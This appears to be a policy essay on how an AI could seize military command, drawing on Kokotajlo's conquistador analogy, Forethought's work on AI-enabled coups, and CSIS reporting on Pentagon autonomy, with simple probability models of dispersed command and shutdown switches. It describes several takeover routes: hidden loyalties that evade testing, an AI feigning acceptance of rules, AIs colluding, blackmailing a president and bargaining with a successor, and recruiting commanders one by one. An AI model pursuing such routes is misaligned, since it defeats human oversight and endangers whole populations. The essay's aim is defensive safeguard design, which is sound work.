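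If the AI holds the command system, the president may be free but unable to get a message through. The AI no longer needs him, but it still needs the officers who receive the orders and the technicians who keep the network running. Their best evidence of the seizure would be the president, or an envoy they know, arriving in person to disown orders that passed every check. Free leaders could also cancel the codes, if the state has kept a way to do so on paper or by courier. Missile crews, who receive the most destructive orders, have very little chance of learning that something is wrong.

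Once machines also do the subordinates' work, notices posted for human subordinates have no effect, and the AI needs only the people who supply fuel, electricity, spare parts and repairs. These people see what the machines do but not the orders the machines receive, so they may not learn of a seizure of power until armed robots surround the parliament.

Armies are still some way from this. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a Ukrainian or Russian attack with one small piloted drone typically takes three to six people. It judges that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, although it also describes Russia's V2U as fully autonomous.

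### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, argues that an AI would not need overwhelming power to take over a state. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and 13 horses. Pizarro had 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually had about a thousand men, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

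Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the region and is fighting within its own ranks. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him. The conquerors had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doubts that these were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have taken Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and gone home. He suggests that the Spaniards and Portuguese also had more experience of this kind of conquest. They knew whom they could betray and when, while the people they met had never dealt with anything similar.

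A moderate advantage might therefore be enough for an AI to take control. It would need better software for piloting drones, breaking into networks and persuading people, but no new physical inventions. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who don't.

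The talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as mainly a matter of convincing people to obey. The conqueror becomes the claimant everyone expects others to follow, and defeats rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, and a rival may change sides without fighting.

Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease was mostly responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo at first partly agreed and added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. He seems right about the early part of the conquest of Mexico, because Moctezuma had been giving orders for Cortés for months before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan. The caveat probably does apply to Peru. By most accounts, an epidemic had killed Atahualpa's father and the chosen heir, which led to the civil war that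 Pizarro found when he arrived. The disputed succession helped make the country so easy to exploit.

Another objection is that these forces were not really small. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. One reader of the talk pointed out that the region's peoples were hostile to each other and were looking for allies themselves. On this view, Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had never conquered, used Cortés as much as he used it. This weakens the claim that a few hundred men conquered Mexico, but it does not much weaken the warning about AI. A faction that wanted to beat its rivals might accept an AI's help for the same reasons Tlaxcala accepted Spanish help, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies.

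The examples also come from a search for successes. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests from one corner of Europe within thirty years can hardly be luck, and that there were no other American empires for the Spaniards to fail against. But he said in the talk that he did not know the full record of failures elsewhere, and his third case is less clear-cut than he suggests. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, secured Hormuz only in 1515, and held ports rather than empires.

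The comparison with AI also has gaps. Conquistadors could live off the land and claim to speak for a powerful king. An AI needs computers and electricity that its opponents may control, and they can try to switch it off, but it can also copy itself. Kokotajlo says his cases prove nothing about AI, but they do make it hard to insist that a takeover requires more strength than everyone else has combined.

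### Coups without soldiers

Kokotajlo's conquerors needed tens of thousands of people to follow them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines what happens when a person who wants power no longer needs followers. It is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

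Even a dictator needs soldiers to fire, officials to process the paperwork and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or go on strike. In 1991, for example, KGB officers refused to storm Yeltsin's headquarters, whereas a unit of robots built to obey the defence minister would have gone in.

Forethought thinks a leader who isn't planning a coup could still end up with military robots that will follow illegal orders. In one of its scenarios, a head of state insists during a crisis that new military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody decides which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. The whole army wouldn't have to consist of machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

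Somebody outside the chain of command could also control the machines. A company executive might build a secret loyalty into an AI, which would hide it during testing and pass it on to the systems it helped to design. A hacker might take over many robots at once through a flaw that they share. Somebody with much better AI than anyone else might build a private army of drones before the state noticed. These scenarios require abilities that AI did not have when Forethought published them. Another of its scenarios requires fewer such abilities. Most officers use the same AI for strategic advice, and plotters break into it and make it tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so each officer who might have resisted thinks he is alone.

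Forethought's remedies try to put back the people whom automation removes, or to make the machines refuse in their place:

- No single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Different groups of machines could answer to different junior officers, so that a general has to go through people to reach them. Alternatively, orders to large groups could need the approval of several officials, with a court able to veto them.
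- The armed forces should buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers should use AI from different developers. Otherwise the one AI that designed everything could have tampered with everything.
- Autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's own judgment.
- Developers should train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Outside auditors should look for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's inner workings and training data.
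- Security at AI companies should hold even against the chief executive.

The off-switch is the most direct of these, but an enemy who got hold of it could disarm the country on the first day of a war. Splitting control of it between several people would help, for the same reasons it does with nuclear codes.

Training machines to refuse unlawful orders is hard because, as Forethought admits, it is often unclear what the law requires, especially in a constitutional crisis when two authorities give opposite answers. An army will also hesitate to buy weapons that may refuse an order, and a president who wants to remove the safeguards can argue that they slow the forces down. Forethought hopes that enough other powerful people would object, because none of them can be sure of ending up in charge.

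### An AI acting for itself

In all of these scenarios, a human is behind the coup. Forethought gives less attention to an AI taking power for itself, but it describes how a human coup could lead to that outcome. The plotters might unknowingly use an AI whose real aims differ from theirs. Their coup would succeed, and the AI would later take power from them.

An AI might well prefer to act through a president, who supplies lawful authority and a familiar face. Subordinates who grow suspicious will suspect the president of ordinary political ambition rather than of being used by an AI. Limits on how many machines one person can command would therefore also hinder an AI that was using that person.

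The argument about refusal applies fully to an AI that seizes command, because soldiers who have been removed can't refuse orders, whether a general or a program wanted them gone. Separate suppliers, off-switches and audits also still help. Auditors face much the same problem with an AI that has its own hidden aim as with one that has a hidden loyalty to its maker.

Other safeguards against people seizing power work poorly when an AI seizes it. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of a model after training, so that people can check later whether anyone has altered it. This would reveal later tampering, but not an aim that the model already had when training ended. Rules about lawful use do little if the AI only pretends to accept them. Sharing the best AI with parliament, auditors and the opposition prevents a president from having a monopoly on good advice, but if the AI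 itself is the danger, it would then be advising every office that is supposed to check the president. Powerful people may restrain each other because nobody knows who would win, but that gives an AI no reason to hold back.

### Where military plans are heading

The American armed forces are automating more and sharing more software, though neither change is complete. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, told every service, combatant command and defence agency to choose at least three AI projects of its own to follow a set of leading ones. Tools from the leading projects are supposed to be available across the whole department at once. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* lists seven leading projects. One of these, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for managing battles and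 supporting decisions, including campaign planning.

The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up its own component.

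This does not yet put one person in charge of a robot army. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is mostly about building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems, and the service components should keep some officers between the top and the machines. The funding suggests how large the effort may become, though. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the 2027 budget request for it was about $54 billion.

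The software that directs the drones may matter more than who commands them. CSIS describes programs that combine reports from sensors, choose targets and assign weapons, and expects that they will soon do so without a human operator. In March 2026 the Pentagon made one such program, Maven Smart System, the core of its plan to connect the armed services. The Navy, the Air Force and the Army are still building their own versions, and every drone manufacturer ships its own.

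CSIS regards this fragmentation as the main American weakness. It wants a single government-owned software layer, with AI at its core, that all the services must adopt and that can direct any approved drone. The case for this is strong in wartime. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that Ukraine's Delta system links every drone, sensor and shooter in one network, while American systems cannot communicate with each other. But that incompatibility would also make it harder for someone who had broken into one system to take over the rest.

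CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for smaller military staffs that rely on AI and can decide in minutes instead of days. It warns that China could cripple a large central staff with cyberattacks and missiles, which is a familiar reason to disperse command. A small staff is harder to hit, but it has fewer people to question an order and gives them less time to do so.

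In June, however, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and then review it every year. According to CSIS, the memorandum also requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems.

### Ten commands and one model

Dispersing command protects a state only if the separate commands fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a country divides its forces among ten commands, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under an attacker's control. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten fall is one in ten billion. If all ten run the same AI model and the attacker would take control through that model, the chance is 10 per cent.

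An attacker who killed one of Iran's provincial commanders in 2026 would have learned nothing about how to stop the next. But if all 31 provincial commands had used the same program to choose targets, anyone who corrupted it would have affected targeting in every province at once.

The table shows what happens if the ten commands are divided equally among several models, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised.

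| Different models in use | All ten commands fall | At least five fall | At least one falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.2% | 65% |

In every row, one command falls on average. Variety makes it much less likely that all the commands fall but more likely that at least one does, so it is a poor choice if a single command could do irreparable damage, for example with nuclear weapons.

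Moving from one supplier to two also helps less than it seems to. The chance of losing the whole force falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half of it nearly doubles. If a few battalions are enough for a coup, the country could be worse off with two suppliers, unless the loyal half is able and willing to stop the other. With five suppliers, the chance of losing at least half the force is much lower than with two.

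All of this assumes that the models are independent. Suppose there are ten models and a 1 per cent chance that they all share a flaw. The chance of losing all ten commands is then about 1 per cent, a hundred million times higher than in the table's last row. Almost all the risk comes from the shared flaw, so the number of suppliers is a poor measure of safety. Forethought expects such flaws if armies rush, because one leading AI may design most of the weapons and reuse the same code. Different companies may also train their models on similar data, rent the same data centres or send updates through the same network.

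Separate AIs might make a deal with each other. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well enough to take over even while they compete, as the conquistadors did. Nobody has tested this with systems that control armies, but the possibility of a deal makes two rival models watching each other less safe than two independent safeguards.

A command that leaves some work to people avoids much of this problem, since the model does not make their decisions. Officers can still fail together if they all take advice from it. Having some staffs plan without AI, or with an older system unconnected to the main one, would help. These staffs would be slower and probably worse at ordinary planning, and a general under pressure to save money would find them easy to cut.

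### A successor who makes a deal

Commands that fail separately may still obey the same lawful superior. An AI could deal directly with a lawful successor, as the United States did after capturing Maduro. It could use blackmail or a scandal to drive a president from office, then reach an agreement with the vice president, who is publicly listed as next in line. A rule against obeying captives would not apply, because the successor would be free and legitimate.

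Devolved command cannot remove this danger, but it can limit what a successor has to offer. A vice president who strikes a bargain with an AI cannot hand over powers that belong to state governors, courts or the legislature. To protect officers who object, a country could also bar an acting president from dismissing senior commanders without the legislature's consent for, say, the first sixty days. However, this rule might leave an honest successor stuck with an incompetent general in the middle of a war.

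It is also unclear whether subordinates should refuse. If a lawful leader openly accepts an AI's terms because the alternative is worse, that resembles a surrender, and a free government may decide to surrender. Subordinates have a much stronger case for refusing if the leader hid the bargain.

### Winning commanders over one at a time

Dispersing power can also give an attacker more people to recruit. Central Mexico had many rulers, and capturing one of them did not give control of the rest. That helped the Mexica abandon Moctezuma, but it also let Cortés recruit allies, who supplied nearly all of his army. Ten independent commanders likewise give an AI ten chances to find somebody ambitious, frightened or deep in debt. It can offer each of them something different and point to those who have already joined.

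Devolved command protects much better against an AI that has seized the centre if commanders warn each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI needs five of ten commanders to cooperate, asks them one at a time, and has an even chance of persuading each. If the first to refuse warns the rest and this ends the attempt, the AI succeeds only if the first five all agree, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. If those who refuse keep quiet, the AI can ask all ten, and at least five agree about 62 per cent of the time.

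An AI could avoid the warnings by approaching all ten at once, which Cortés could not do. But then it would have no early converts to show to the others, and everyone who refused would know immediately that something was happening. Even odds also overstate the AI's chances, at least with commanders who know that the others will report them.

Commanders should therefore be required to tell their colleagues, as well as headquarters, about any such approach, since headquarters may itself have been captured. They also need a way to do so outside the command network, such as regular meetings in person. More contact gives a disloyal commander more chances to recruit the others, but without any contact each commander has to decide alone, like the officers in Forethought's scenario who all hear from the same adviser that resistance is over.

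Dispersal also gives the AI more to do. The AI could take control of a single centre with one successful threat or bargain, but winning over ten commands would take time and leave behind people who refused and know about the attempt.

### Switching systems off together

Suppose officials discover that an AI is spreading through military computers. They may need to shut down data centres, networks and drones within the hour, because a single site left on could let the AI keep spreading. A state with devolved command seems badly suited to this. If ten commands must each shut down their own systems, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so in time, all ten will succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. A central office that could shut everything down itself, with the same 90 per cent chance, would do far better.

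That comparison holds only while people control the central office. If the AI has seized it, the switch there is useless or worse, and only the 35 per cent remains. Partial success also helps against an enemy that needs particular machines, because nine commands that switch off in time still deny it nine-tenths of the force.

A better arrangement is to make stopping easier than starting. An attack order could require the centre and several commanders to agree, while any two of the ten commanders could shut everything down without the centre. Requiring two would prevent a single commander from disarming the country. To use invented figures, suppose each commander has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the danger, independently of the others. The chance that at least two notice is then about 99 per cent. If each also has a 1 per cent chance per year of pressing the switch by mistake, the chance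 of a false shutdown is about 0.4 per cent per year. This slightly overstates the risk, because it counts any two mistakes in the same year as a shutdown.

The commanders may all err for the same reason, as they may with launch authority. An enemy could send all ten of them false evidence that an AI had seized command, then attack while the machines were off. A shutdown should therefore stop autonomous weapons and AI planning tools but leave the forces that people operate by hand, including any the state relies on to deter a nuclear attack. The switch also has to work without the software it is meant to stop.

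An uncompromised central command can still act faster than individual commanders, so a state gains little by taking the switch away from it. The state can keep a central switch and also give commanders their own.

Getting anyone to dare to use either is the harder problem. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. A commander in such a war who distrusted the software would have to give up most of his army's firepower on suspicion alone, with the enemy a few miles away. He would probably wait for proof, unless his troops had practised fighting without drones.
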